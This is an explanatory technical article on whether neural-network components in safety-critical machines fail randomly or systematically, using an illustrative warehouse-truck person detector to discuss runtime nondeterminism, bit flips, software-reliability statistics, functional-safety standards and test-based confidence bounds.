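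Compiling a network for a particular chip, with a tool such as Nvidia's TensorRT, can also change its output. *Energy-efficient operation of neural operators for virtual sensing* (2026) reports that TensorRT's documentation covers the repeatability of a finished build separately from the choices made during building. A finished build can give the same output for the same input every time and still differ from the network that the engineers tested. The truck's makers should therefore test the compiled detector on the truck's own computer and treat a rebuild as a change to the component.

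### Late, missing and reordered images

When engineers say that the truck met "the same scene" twice, they usually mean the same arrangement of people and racks. But the detector's input is a series of images, which can differ even if the scene repeats exactly and the camera adds no noise.

The truck's camera takes an image every 100 milliseconds. Suppose that the detector normally needs 60 milliseconds per image but occasionally needs 230, and that the software always takes the newest image when the detector becomes free. Suppose also that the makers have reduced false alarms by braking only when two consecutive processed images contain a person. A worker steps out, and the detector finds her in images 4, 5, 7 and 8 but misses her in image 6. (All these figures are illustrative.)

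| Images processed | Images with a box | Truck brakes after |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4, 5, 7, 8 | image 5 |
| 4, 6, 7, 8 (image 5 skipped) | 4, 7, 8 | image 8 |

In the second run the truck brakes 300 milliseconds later and, at 1.5 metres per second, travels another 45 centimetres in that time. The detector gives the same output for a given image in both runs, and the rule that counts the images works as programmed. The difference comes from a delay that neither the detector nor the rule controls.

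Such delays can occur when other programs compete for the processor or when a chip gets hot and slows down. One of the Raspberry Pi boards reached 88 to 91 degrees Celsius under sustained load, which made its running times vary, although its outputs stayed correct. Identical hardware can also differ in speed. *Characterizing the Performance of Accelerated Jetson Edge Devices* (2025) cites earlier work that found significant differences in inference time between units of the same model of Jetson, Nvidia's small computer for robots and similar devices.

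With more than one sensor, the order of arrival also matters. If the truck also had a laser scanner, its software might combine each image with the most recent scan. If a scan arrived a few milliseconds late, the software would pair the image with the previous scan, which would show a walking person in a different place. Programmers can prevent this by time-stamping each measurement when the sensor takes it and pairing measurements by those times.

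Other remedies limit the delay or at least make it visible. The software can run on a fixed schedule and treat a missing result as a fault, so that the truck brakes if no new result arrives within, say, 150 milliseconds. It can also record which images the detector processed and in what order. Without this record, engineers who replayed every image the camera took would see the truck in the example brake on time and conclude that nothing was wrong.

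### Models that draw at random

Some components vary because their designers want them to. A language model gives each candidate token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose that a planner built in this way gives a score of 2 to "brake" and 1 to "continue". At a temperature of 1 it brakes in 73 percent of draws, at 0.5 in 88 percent and at 2 in 62 percent. As T approaches zero, the share approaches 100 percent, which is why engineers treat temperature zero as "always take the best".

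Engineers can also leave dropout on in service, so that the network switches off a random set of units on each run. Some researchers run the same image through such a network perhaps 20 times and treat the spread of the answers as a sign of the model's uncertainty. The average answer still varies a little from one set of 20 runs to the next. If the engineers chose the 20 sets of switched-off units once and reused them, the component would be deterministic again.

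Diffusion planners start from random noise, such as a scatter of points across the floor, and turn it into a path over several steps, guided by the camera images. For the same images, different noise may lead to a path left or right of a pallet. This is useful because both paths may be good, while a model trained to output their average would steer into the pallet.

Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction in words and output movements. Not all of them use random sampling. OpenVLA, an open model for robot arms, represents movements as tokens, and its published example code turns random sampling off. Physical Intelligence's π0, whose weights became public in 2025, generates each short sequence of movements from random noise. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, a driving model published in October 2025, writes out its reasoning and then produces a path by diffusion. These models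 are for research or for developers to build on. Companies that already run driverless cars publish little about whether their planners use random sampling.

A fixed seed makes the random numbers repeat, as it does in training, but it controls nothing else. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates the randomness of sampling, which a fixed seed removes, from numerical variation, which can be removed only with deterministic kernels and batch-invariant serving. The image generators that Conde and colleagues studied had fixed seeds, but their outputs still changed with the batch. The output of one of them, Janus-Pro, changed about as much when it always took the most probable token as when it sampled.

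A robot that carries its own computer avoids the batch problem, so a seed can make its outputs repeatable if the chip and the software stay the same. Each random draw depends on how many draws came before it, so a seed set only at startup is not enough to reproduce a later decision. Engineers need to record the generator's state at each decision, or set and record a new seed each time.

Resetting a sampling planner's random generator to the same seed before every image makes its behaviour repeatable, but it can also turn an occasional error into a persistent one. Suppose that the planner wrongly drives on in 2 percent of draws when a particular person stands ahead (again an illustrative figure). If it makes a fresh, independent draw for each image and the scene hardly changes, the chance that it drives on for three images in a row is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. If the makers instead reset the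 generator before every image to a seed that happens to lead to "continue" for this scene, the planner will probably choose "continue" for the next image too, and the truck will keep going. The makers could at least reproduce the error afterwards.

If the planner makes a fresh random draw on every run, a single test of each scene proves little. Ten runs of this scene would all end in braking with a probability of 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent, so a tester could easily conclude that the planner always stops. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that language models should not be forced to be deterministic at all, because variation is essential to them. For a truck that must stop for people, variation is a reason to run each test scene many times, but hardly a reason to prefer random braking.

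### Bit flips and silent data corruption

A computer's memory and circuits hold numbers as electrical states, and a disturbance such as a particle from cosmic radiation can change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. The effect depends on which bit it hits. In the unit worked by hand earlier, the outline weight was 2, the rack weight was −1, and the score was 0.69. If the computer stores each weight in the usual 32-bit format, one flipped bit can have any of these effects:

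| Flipped bit | New weight | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.69 | "person" |
| Last digit of the outline weight | 2.0000002 | 0.69 | "person" |
| Sign of the rack weight | 1 instead of −1 | 0.80 | "person" |
| Highest exponent bit of the outline weight | 0 instead of 2 | 0.31 | no person |

A bit flip in a stored weight affects every image until the software reloads the weights. A flip in an intermediate result affects only the image the network is processing, which on the truck means a tenth of a second.

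Researchers usually study the effect by injecting errors. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for fault analysis and alleviation in accelerator systems* (2021) reports 20,000 such runs for each of several networks. With 16 errors in a run, about 70 percent of the results from YOLO, a widely used object detector, contained deviations. Its mean average precision, a summary measure of detection quality, fell by 8.95 percent, and more than 1 percent of runs halted the system. A small network for sequences was much less affected. These figures describe what happens once errors occur, and a truck should expect far fewer than 16 errors in one run.

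Natural error rates are harder to find because the errors that matter most, called silent data corruption, raise no alarm. Google engineers reported in 2021 that they had found a few miscalculating processor cores per several thousand machines. Meta reported in 2024 that silent data corruption caused six interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 GPUs. That is roughly one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ per GPU-hour.

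This rate falls within the hourly band that IEC 61508 sets for level 2, but the comparison is rough. Meta's chips ran at full load in data centres, and the count leaves out corruption that nobody noticed. On the other hand, many corrupted values would never make a detector miss a person. Even so, hardware errors cannot be assumed negligible beside the standard's targets. They are random failures as the standard defines them, so its established methods apply.

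Memory with error-correcting codes stores extra bits to repair a single flipped bit, but it does not protect the arithmetic. Software can reject intermediate values outside the range seen in testing, which would catch a weight that had become enormous but not one that had become 0. The truck could also process a stored image at regular intervals and compare the result with a recorded answer. This check works only if the detector is deterministic, and it finds lasting damage but not a flip that affected only one image.

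To catch transient errors, the truck needs two computers that process every image and compare results. Computers with different kernels would round differently and disagree in the last digits on every image, as in the Raspberry Pi test, so an exact comparison would constantly raise false alarms. To avoid this, the makers could allow a small tolerance, use identical computers and software, or calculate in integers.

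### Cummings's argument about weapons

Run-time randomness is central to a policy argument by Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former US Navy fighter pilot. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), she argues that generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) can introduce "uncontrolled non-determinism" and is highly unsuitable for weapons. She charts AI systems by their non-determinism and their danger to people. Generative AI in weapons ranks highest on both, with driverless cars and aircraft just below. She uses "deterministic" in its usual sense.

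In her earlier position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings makes the broader claim that neural networks in general give a different output every time they run, even with the same input. This is not true of neural networks as a class. The Raspberry Pi classifiers returned identical bytes, and even the image generators of Conde and colleagues repeated their outputs exactly when the batch and the chip stayed the same. A neural network's output varies if its software samples at random, its arithmetic changes, or its hardware fails, and engineers can establish which of these applies to a given product.

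The 2026 wording, that generative AI "can" introduce such variation, is easier to defend. Whether the variation is uncontrolled depends on where the model runs. If a weapon sent requests to a shared commercial server, the answers would vary with other customers' traffic, and the provider might replace the model without notice. The weapon's operator could control neither. If the model ran on the weapon's own computer, designers could control the variation with known methods. They could switch off sampling or record every seed, and they could also fix the batch size and keep the software unchanged. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, deterministic serving took about 60 percent more time, which could matter in a fast engagement.

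In a 2025 paper's analysis of self-driving car crashes, 50 percent involved possible false detections, where a car braked for something that was not there and another vehicle hit it from behind. Another 33 percent followed unexpected actions by other people, 10 percent involved missed detections and 7 percent involved planning mistakes. The paper lists shadows as a possible cause of the false detections. Such an error does not require randomness, because a deterministic detector that mistakes a certain shadow for an obstacle will do so every time that image recurs. The paper also states that self-driving cars did not yet contain generative AI, so these crashes are not evidence about the randomness of generative models.

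A system can therefore score well on her determinism axis and still be dangerous. Ladkin and colleagues point out that deterministic software may be unpredictable in practice. In their example, a short calculation is repeated so many times that a tiny change at the start can reverse the answer. The 2025 paper suggests that estimates of uncertainty could replace repeatability on the axis, but uncertainty about whether an answer is correct is different from the chance that it will change on a second run. A chart for deciding which systems to permit would need to show the two separately.

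This criticism weakens her chart more than her practical recommendations. The 2025 paper calls for a ban on generative AI in weapons until its fabrications become predictable. The 2026 paper, which covers AI in weapons more widely, prefers strict governance and testing to outright bans, because the same technology has many civilian uses. It asks governments to invest in physical test ranges, arguing that false detections and trouble with unexpected behaviour emerged as major problems only after self-driving cars reached real streets. Determinism makes such tests more useful, because a system that samples without recording its draws may not repeat a failure when engineers replay the inputs.

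## If the function is fixed, why do its failures look random?

A warehouse manager who logged the truck's misses might record two in March, none in April and one in May (these numbers are invented, like all the truck's figures). The dates would look as random as those on which light bulbs fail, but the detector would repeat every miss if it received the same images again. The misses would be irregular because people step into the truck's path in an unplanned order and the detector gets only some of the resulting images wrong.

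### Faults that repeat and failures that surprise

Ordinary software behaves in the same way. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, accepts that a program that has failed on some input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. But nobody knows when a triggering input will next arrive, so nobody knows when the program will next fail, and engineers need probabilities for design faults as much as for worn parts. Littlewood therefore objects to the usual contrast between random and systematic failures, which seems to imply that design faults call only for deterministic arguments. The word "systematic" describes the fault mechanism, the way a fault turns into a failure once the triggering input has arrived, whereas people who depend on the system care about the failure process, the sequence of failures they meet in use.

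The truck's braking distance is wrong for every load above one tonne, so the fault is regular. But if such loads come up on 3 percent of trips, in no fixed order, a worker about to cross the truck's path faces a 3 percent chance that the braking distance is wrong on that trip.

A failure probability of this kind applies to a program in a particular environment. Littlewood gives the example of operating systems, whose reliability can differ greatly between sites. Delseny and colleagues consider a pedestrian detector that errs on one obstacle in a thousand. In a city, where the car meets an obstacle every minute, the detector fails 0.06 times per hour. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, it fails 0.001 times per hour. The failure rate is 60 times higher in the city, although the detector is the same and the obstacles are assumed to be equally hard to recognise.

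Faults also differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Littlewood reproduces figures from a 1984 study of nine IBM software products, which sorted faults by how long a user would run the system, on average, before meeting a given fault. In every product, about a third of the faults were so rare that a user would meet each one about once in 5,000 years. At most about 1 percent were in the most frequent class, where the average was 19 months. How often a fault causes failures depends on how often the inputs in its failure region (the inputs on which the program gives an unacceptable output) turn up in use, not on the length of the faulty code.

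Testing tends to find large faults first, so further debugging improves reliability less and less. In one command and control system that Littlewood discusses, testers had run the software for 6,380 seconds by the 40th failure, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. By the 130th failure, the testing time had grown nearly twelvefold, to 74,364 seconds, but the estimate had grown less than fourfold, to 1,054 seconds.

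A repair can also add a new fault, which may be worse than the old one. For safety-critical software, Littlewood calls it conservative to treat the repaired program as new and count only its failure-free operation since the last repair. The reason for caution is stronger with a retrained detector, because retraining can change every weight.

### A fixed unit with a changing miss rate

Littlewood makes his argument in words, but it fits in one line:

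p = Σₓ P(x) · F(x)

Here x runs over all possible inputs, and P(x) is how often each input occurs in use. Together, the P(x) values form the operational profile. For a frozen deterministic model, F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it does not. The model determines F, and the environment determines P. The failure probability p is then the share of use that falls inside the failure region. If the model draws at random while it runs, like the planner that drove on in 2 percent of draws, F(x) can also take values between 0 and 1. Statisticians call the same sum the model's risk, meaning its average error over all the inputs it might receive. Safety engineers use the word to cover the severity of harm as well.

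The hand-worked unit calculates 2 × outline − rack − 0.5 and reports a person when its score is at least 0.5, which happens when this sum is zero or more. If the rack value stays at 0.5, the sum is 2 × outline − 1, so the unit reports a person exactly when the outline value is at least 0.5. For images that contain a person, the failure region is every outline value below 0.5.

Camera images fluctuate slightly even when nothing moves, because the sensor is noisy. Suppose this noise shifts the outline value by a random amount that follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. Without noise, the unit would receive an outline value of 0.60 for a worker standing upright and 0.52 for another who is bending down. The table gives the share of images in which each worker's value falls into each range.

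| Outline value received | Output | F | Upright worker (0.60) | Bending worker (0.52) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | no person | 1 | 2.3% | 34.5% |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | "person" | 0 | 13.6% | 38.1% |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | "person" | 0 | 34.1% | 21.9% |
| 0.60 or more | "person" | 0 | 50.0% | 5.5% |

Only the first row counts towards the sum. The unit misses the upright worker in about 2.3 percent of images, because a miss requires a downward error of at least two standard deviations. It misses the bending worker in about 34 percent, because a downward error of 0.02 is enough.

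If 90 percent of the people the truck meets are upright and 10 percent are bending, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 2.3 + 0.1 × 34.5, or about 5.5 percent. If the warehouse then puts packing tables along the aisle and half the people are bending, the miss rate rises to about 18 percent, even though the weights, the threshold and the noise have not changed. The 5.5 percent measured before the tables arrived was correct, but it depended as much on how often people bent in that aisle as on the unit.

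### Noise, scenes, ambiguity and gaps

A miss can have several origins, and collecting more training images helps with only some of them.

Sensor noise is the most obviously random source of error. A better camera or averaging several images would reduce it, but more training images would not. If the software averages the outline values of four successive images, and the noise in each is independent, the standard deviation falls from 0.05 to 0.025. The miss rate then drops from 2.3 percent to about 0.003 percent for the upright worker, and from 34 to 21 percent for the bending worker. However, the software has to wait 300 milliseconds for the last of the four images.

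Reducing noise can increase misses. If a worker's value without noise would be 0.48, just inside the failure region, the unit reports him only when noise raises the value enough. It misses him in about 66 percent of images when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, in about 79 percent when the standard deviation is 0.025, and in every image when there is no noise.

The variety of scenes determines how often the truck encounters situations that cause errors, as the packing tables did, but it causes no errors by itself. More images from the warehouse help the makers estimate the mix of scenes and include the harder ones in training, but the makers still cannot predict who will walk round the corner next.

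Some scenes are ambiguous because the input does not determine the correct answer. Suppose that a coat hanging from a rack sometimes produces the same two numbers as a real person, an outline value of 0.55 and a rack value of 0.5, and that 70 of every 100 images with these values contain a person. The unit answers "person" and is wrong for 30 of every 100 such images. If it answered "no person", it would be wrong for 70. A function must give one answer for one input, so no function of these two numbers can make fewer than 30 errors per 100 such images. The Bayes risk is the lowest error that any function of the inputs could reach, averaged over all inputs, and the excess risk is the amount by which a model's error exceeds it. Delseny and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate either figure in practice, because that would require the exact probability of every combination of input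 and truth.

Collecting more images of the same kind does not change the Bayes risk, but recording more information in each image lowers it. A thermal camera, for example, would distinguish the coat from the person, so ambiguity depends on both the scene and the sensor.

The makers can also choose which kind of unavoidable error the component makes more often. The formula counts every failure as 1, but if they replace the 1 with the harm that the failure does, the sum gives the expected harm. If hitting a person is 100 times as bad as stopping for nothing, and an image has a 30 percent chance of containing a person, the expected harm is 0.3 × 100 = 30 for driving on and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for braking. Braking is therefore better, even though it will be unnecessary seven times in ten. Delseny and colleagues note that ordinary loss functions do not distinguish between a missed pedestrian and a needless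 stop.

More training data helps most when it fills gaps. Suppose the training images included almost nobody in a dark coat against dark shelves, so the network's earlier layers give such a person an outline value of only 0.40. The unit then misses her in about 98 percent of images. If the makers add a few hundred such images and retrain, and the value rises to 0.65, the miss rate falls to about 0.1 percent. Adding another million pictures of people in yellow vests instead could leave her value at 0.40.

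Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty "aleatoric", from the Latin for dice, if it remains however much training data they collect, and "epistemic", from the Greek for knowledge, if it comes from the model not having learned enough. Noise and ambiguity are aleatoric, and gaps in the training data are epistemic. A measured miss rate combines misses from all three causes, so a team that sees 5.5 percent has to look at the individual misses to find out whether to buy a better camera or photograph more people in dark coats.

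### Deterministic and still unpredictable

Peter Ladkin, Harold Thimbleby and Martyn Thomas argue that statistical models can describe the failures of deterministic software, because determinism and predictability are different properties. Statistics deals with uncertainty, and an observer can be very uncertain about what a deterministic process will do. Some people object to Littlewood's conclusion on the grounds that software execution is deterministic, therefore not stochastic, and so its failures cannot be modelled statistically. Ladkin and colleagues regard this objection as a simple confusion.

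Their example is the pseudo-random generator, the kind of formula that supplies the random numbers in training. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 and so on, and it produces the same series every time. Anyone who has the rule and the starting number can work out every later number. To someone who has neither, the numbers seem to jump about, but that person can still correctly say that half of them are below 8 over a full cycle. Real generators have such long cycles, and rules so hard to run backwards, that an observer may need more computing power than anyone has to predict the next number. Programmers still want generators to be deterministic, because they need to reproduce a program's behaviour to test it.

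The truck's detector is hard to predict for two reasons. The next image does not exist yet, and once it does, the quickest known way to find out whether the detector will miss the person is to run it. Littlewood relies on the first reason, and the second resembles the difficulty of predicting the generator.

Engineers design a pseudorandom number generator so that its outputs spread evenly, but nobody has done this for the detector's misses, and the difference matters for the statistics. If the night shift wears dark coats, a week's misses may all fall between midnight and six. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas establish that a deterministic program can have a failure probability. They do not show that its failures follow the simplest model, a Bernoulli process, in which every run has the same chance of failing regardless of earlier runs. The strongest criticism of software failure rates begins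 with this unproven assumption.

### The case against a failure rate for software

Much functional-safety practice assigns no probability to design faults. The aviation software standard DO-178C warns that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate for it. Engineers who follow the standard meet more objectives when a failure could have worse consequences, and they assign probabilities only to hardware. Daniels and Tudor (2022) defend this practice in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They argue that software, unlike mechanical parts, does not corrode, wear or vary from one item to the next. They accept that each run of a program ends in success or failure, but deny that the probability of success is usually the same each time, as the Bernoulli assumption requires.

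One of their examples is a program that adds 1 to a 16-bit counter on every run. The counter can hold at most 65,535. The program works correctly 65,535 times, which would make a statistician watching it very confident, but on the next run the counter returns to zero and the output is wrong. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs without failure for 35,040 hours and then fails on 29 February 2020. They also doubt that a million copies running for an hour each are equivalent to one copy running for a million hours, because the short runs never reach problems that build up over time.

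They would spend the effort on formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and on better requirements. The aviation record supports them. By their account, no passenger jet has ever been destroyed because software developed to the standard's previous version, DO-178B, failed to implement its requirements correctly, in nearly 30 years and with some 27,000 commercial jets in service in 2021. The accidents in which software did play a part came from wrong requirements. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw partly because its software, as specified, held back the ground spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing-gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. (Tudor's company makes a formal-verification tool that the paper reports on favourably, though the accident record does not depend on it.)

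Littlewood's side can answer the counter and calendar examples. The formula allows x to be the whole history of inputs since the program started, so a run of 65,536 steps is simply one of the histories on which the program fails, and the failure probability still exists. In both examples, the observed use contained none of the inputs that mattered, so the observer's estimate of P(x) was poor. The disagreement then becomes whether anybody can find out the failure probability, rather than whether it means anything, and Daniels and Tudor's case is stronger on this question. A warehouse also has rare conditions that observation can miss, such as the annual stocktake, when fifty temporary workers sit on the floor and count boxes.

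Daniels and Tudor concede that the assumption of a constant probability may hold in some cases, such as a software interlock built from pure logic with no stored state. A detector that handles each image separately is also stateless, so the counter example does not apply to it. The example does apply to a detector that tracks people from one image to the next. Their remedy, however, is mostly unavailable for a learned detector, whose only specification is its training images. They identify requirements as the weak point in aviation software, and requirements make up nearly the whole design of a learned component.

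Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, applies the traditional position to AI. She argues that AI developers have borrowed hardware techniques without noticing what those techniques assume. For example, failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences, works for parts with known, measured failure rates. Software failures have causes in the design, so in her view measuring an AI component's safety through random failures is infeasible and distracts from finding the cause. She recommends analysing the whole system within a defined operational domain. She still uses frequencies in her example risk assessment, which grades how likely a hazard is, with one grade running from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. She also calls machine-learning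 models non-deterministic, which is not true of a frozen detector, but her argument about systematic causes does not depend on that claim.

### The case for a probability of activation

Proponents of the opposing view accept that the faults are systematic and estimate how often use will activate them. Britain's nuclear industry has taken this approach. The software-based protection system at the Sizewell B power station had a required probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³, according to Littlewood, and engineers tested the software statistically after licensing.

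*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, by a group at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, extends the reasoning to learned components. It starts from the same fact as the traditionalists, that a learned component always delivers the same output given the same input and state, and then gives two reasons for a probabilistic target. Systematic faults are very likely to remain in such a component whatever its developers do, and good techniques exist for estimating how often those faults become active. The first reason is weaker for conventional software, because developers can hope to remove nearly all of the faults.

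Their worked example is a car that must stop at stop signs. A dangerous failure occurs when the component reports with confidence that there is no sign although there is one, and the target is a probability below 0.002. They separate two kinds of input. Within the intended scope, public roads in Germany, test images can show how often the component fails. Outside it, for example after the car crosses into France, no representative test exists, so they assume the worst and count every such input as a failure:

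p ≤ p_test · (1 − p_out) + p_out

Here p_test is the upper limit on the failure rate that testing supports, and p_out is the probability that the car is outside the scope. If p_out is 0.0005, the permitted p_test is (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. Situations outside the scope therefore take up a quarter of the permitted failure rate of 0.002. The estimate of p_out comes partly from data on where cars travel and partly from expert judgement, which the group wants to be pessimistic.

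A developer who has met the 0.002 target has no reason, based on the target alone, to correct a fault that would be easy to correct. The safety argument therefore has a second branch, parallel to the first, in which the developer must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. This branch keeps the traditional requirement to find and remove causes of failure.

### Model error as a kind of hardware error

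Some engineers go further and place model error in the same category as hardware error. Delseny and colleagues argue that learned components have both systematic and random errors, and that today's software standards are unsuitable for them because those standards address only systematic errors. They want the component's specification to state an acceptable error rate, as it does for hardware. Their case for random errors concerns training, not a frozen detector, but the recommendation doesn't depend on that case, because Littlewood's argument also leads to a specified error rate.

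Some probabilities describe observed frequencies, as with dice or thousands of identical power supplies. For rare events with little history, Delseny and colleagues prefer the subjective interpretation, where a probability expresses how strongly a well-informed person expects the event. They treat such a probability as a tool for building arguments, not as a property of the world. For example, an engineer who had next week's images could state exactly which ones the deterministic detector will miss, and would no longer need the 5.5 percent probability.

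In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) sketch a procedure in which engineers train the model, measure its errors in controlled experiments, and add a margin from statistical learning theory that limits how much worse the model can be on new data than on the data it has seen. If the resulting error rate is too high, the engineers retrain the model with more data. Otherwise, they enter the rate in the system's hazard analysis alongside the hardware failure rates. Kaindl and Kramer conjecture that engineers could handle error rates that depend on the situation the same way they handle hardware failure probabilities that change with temperature.

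The comparison with temperature works for the arithmetic, since upright and bending workers are like two temperatures, with miss rates of 2.3 and 34.5 percent, and the engineer weights each rate by how often that posture occurs. The margin is a greater problem. Delseny and colleagues calculate that a classic version of it would take around 10¹⁵ training examples to guarantee a gap of about 10⁻⁵ for a deep network, and Kaindl and Kramer say that usable limits for deep learning are only just emerging. They present their work as a vision paper and acknowledge that when engineers add hand-picked hard cases after each round of their loop, the training data no longer resemble the conditions that the statistics assume.

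Hardware also fails in ways that a detector does not. Identical power supplies wear out at different times, so a second one will probably still be working when the first stops. Two copies of a detector miss the same person when given the same image. Duplicating the detector therefore helps far less than a hardware engineer would expect, since it protects against almost nothing except faults in the computer.

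Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, rely on independence in a similar way. They propose that if three or more redundant components work independently, manufacturers could class a wrong output from them as a "safe fault", a term in the car standard ISO 26262 for combinations of faults so unlikely that they need no further protection. They ask for different models, training data and teams, because copies of one component would not be independent. Whether these differences make the errors independent is an empirical question, and the precedent from software engineering is discouraging. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same tests substantially more often than expected.

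### What the choice means for the truck

Suppose the truck fails to brake for the worker crouching beside a rack. An engineer who assigns no probability to design faults looks for the cause in the images or the training, and considers the component unfit for service until that cause is removed. An engineer who treats the detector like hardware compares the miss with the specified failure rate and may find that the rate has not been exceeded. Littlewood's view requires both looking for the cause, because the miss will recur whenever somebody crouches there, and then re-estimating how often inputs will fall in the remaining failure region.

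The views also lead to different designs. If the makers may not state a failure probability for the detector and cannot apply the usual software methods to it, they have to assign the safety requirement to another component. Morikawa and Matsubara describe the standard solution, a monitor that is sufficiently independent of the learned component. On the truck this could be a conventional laser scanner that cuts the motor when anything stands within stopping distance. The monitor then has to meet the full safety integrity level, and the detector counts as an ordinary component that may, for instance, slow the truck early so that the scanner rarely has to act. This works only if a simple device can recognise the danger. A scanner can detect that something is close, but no simple device can tell a person from a pallet.

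If the makers accept a probability of activation, the detector can perform part of the safety function, but they must show that their test images resemble the real mix of scenes in the warehouse. They would have to show the same if they described the detector's errors as hardware failures, but they would also be tempted to multiply failure rates as if the errors were independent. That could make the system look thousands of times safer than it is.

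Much of the disagreement comes from IEC 61508's definition of a random failure, which requires both unpredictable timing and physical degradation. A detector's misses occur at unpredictable times but don't result from degradation, so they are not random failures under the standard. This applies even to misses caused by sensor noise, since the camera is working as its maker intended. Two engineers may therefore agree about every fact while one calls a miss systematic because of its cause and the other calls it random because of its timing. They still differ when one of them claims to know the operational profile well enough to estimate the miss rate.

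### How the standards classify a model's errors

IEC 61508 mostly follows the traditional view. Kaindl and Kramer note that its software part does not require anyone to quantify failure probabilities. However, a non-mandatory annex to its seventh part explains how to estimate them from long, failure-free use of exactly the same software. With such a record, developers might show that a program built for level 1 also satisfies level 2.

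In the car industry, ISO 26262 also addresses random failures only for hardware. Its companion ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise although nothing has broken, because a sensor or an algorithm is not good enough for the situation. Morikawa and Matsubara note that ISO 21448 treats a wrong output from a learned component as the result of a performance limitation, while they treat it like a component failure in their own redundant design. For a car maker that follows ISO 21448, it matters little whether the error is labelled "random" or "systematic", because the work consists of finding the conditions that trigger the limitation, such as low sun or dark clothing, reducing their effect and arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

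ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, was still a proposal when the Fraunhofer group wrote in 2022. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. It lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements as separate sources of risk. A detector's failure to spot a pedestrian fits most naturally under output insufficiencies, so the car industry has in effect given model errors their own category.

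For machinery and other fields that follow IEC 61508, the main document is the technical report TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which the British catalogue still listed as current in August 2026. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2023) had a section on vulnerability to random hardware failures, another on designing AI systems with statistical evaluation, and an annex on how far IEC 61508's software part applies to AI. It therefore keeps the category of random hardware failure intact and admits statistics as one measure among several. According to its introduction, developers can show that a model is compatible with functional-safety requirements when a known scientific relationship connects inputs and outputs, but this is hard to demonstrate when no such relationship exists. The truck's detector has no such relationship.

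A technical report is only informative, and nobody has to comply with it, as the certification company Nemko stresses. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, that will contain requirements. DIN, the German standards body, lists the first part as a project begun in February 2025 and intended for use with the existing functional-safety standards. BSI, its British counterpart, describes specific details on machine learning within the same scope as the original. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples of application and was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

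The new specification is meant to work alongside IEC 61508, so it will probably keep the distinction between random and systematic failures and add rules for learned components. Until it is published, the truck's makers can use the guidance in TR 5469 and borrow ideas from the car standards, although those standards do not apply to a vehicle that never leaves the warehouse. To state a failure probability for the detector, they have to justify the figure themselves, starting with how many images they tested and how they chose them.

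## What does a target such as 95 percent confidence establish?

The truck's makers might advertise a person detector that "achieves 95 percent". That could mean at least four different things. The truck's figures are again invented.

| Claim | What it would mean for the truck |
|---|---|
| 95 percent accuracy | The detector gave the right answer on 9,500 of the 10,000 images in the makers' test set. |
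| 95 percent reliability | When a person steps into the truck's path, the detector finds them in time on 95 of 100 occasions. |
| A bound at 95 percent confidence | After 2,995 test encounters without a miss, the makers conclude that the detector misses at most one person in 1,000, using a procedure that gives a correct bound at least 95 percent of the time. |
| A confidence score of 0.95 | The network attached the number 0.95 to one box in one image. |

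Accuracy is the share of correct results on a test set, so it depends on what the test set contains. If 9,500 images show empty aisles and 500 show a person, a detector that never reports anybody is 95 percent accurate. Reliability is a prediction of how a system will perform in use. A truck that stops for people with 95 percent reliability would drive on towards one person in twenty, which would make it useless as a protective system. A confidence score applies to a single detection box, and how far it can be trusted depends on the detector's calibration.

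In the claim "we have 95 percent confidence that the detector misses at most one person in 1,000", the 95 percent describes the test procedure, and the one in 1,000 describes the detector. "We have 95 percent confidence in the detector" is therefore incomplete, because it gives no bound on the miss rate. After 59 successful tests, the makers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the detector misses at most 5 percent of people, and after 2,995 successful tests, at most 0.1 percent.

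### How many tests without a miss?

Suppose that the detector misses a person in a randomly chosen encounter with probability p, and that the encounters are independent. It handles one encounter correctly with probability 1 − p, and n encounters in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector that misses 5 percent of people gets through ten encounters without a miss about 60 percent of the time, so ten successes are weak evidence that it is any better than that. It gets through 59 only 4.8 percent of the time. Testers choose n so that this chance is at most 5 percent:

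(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

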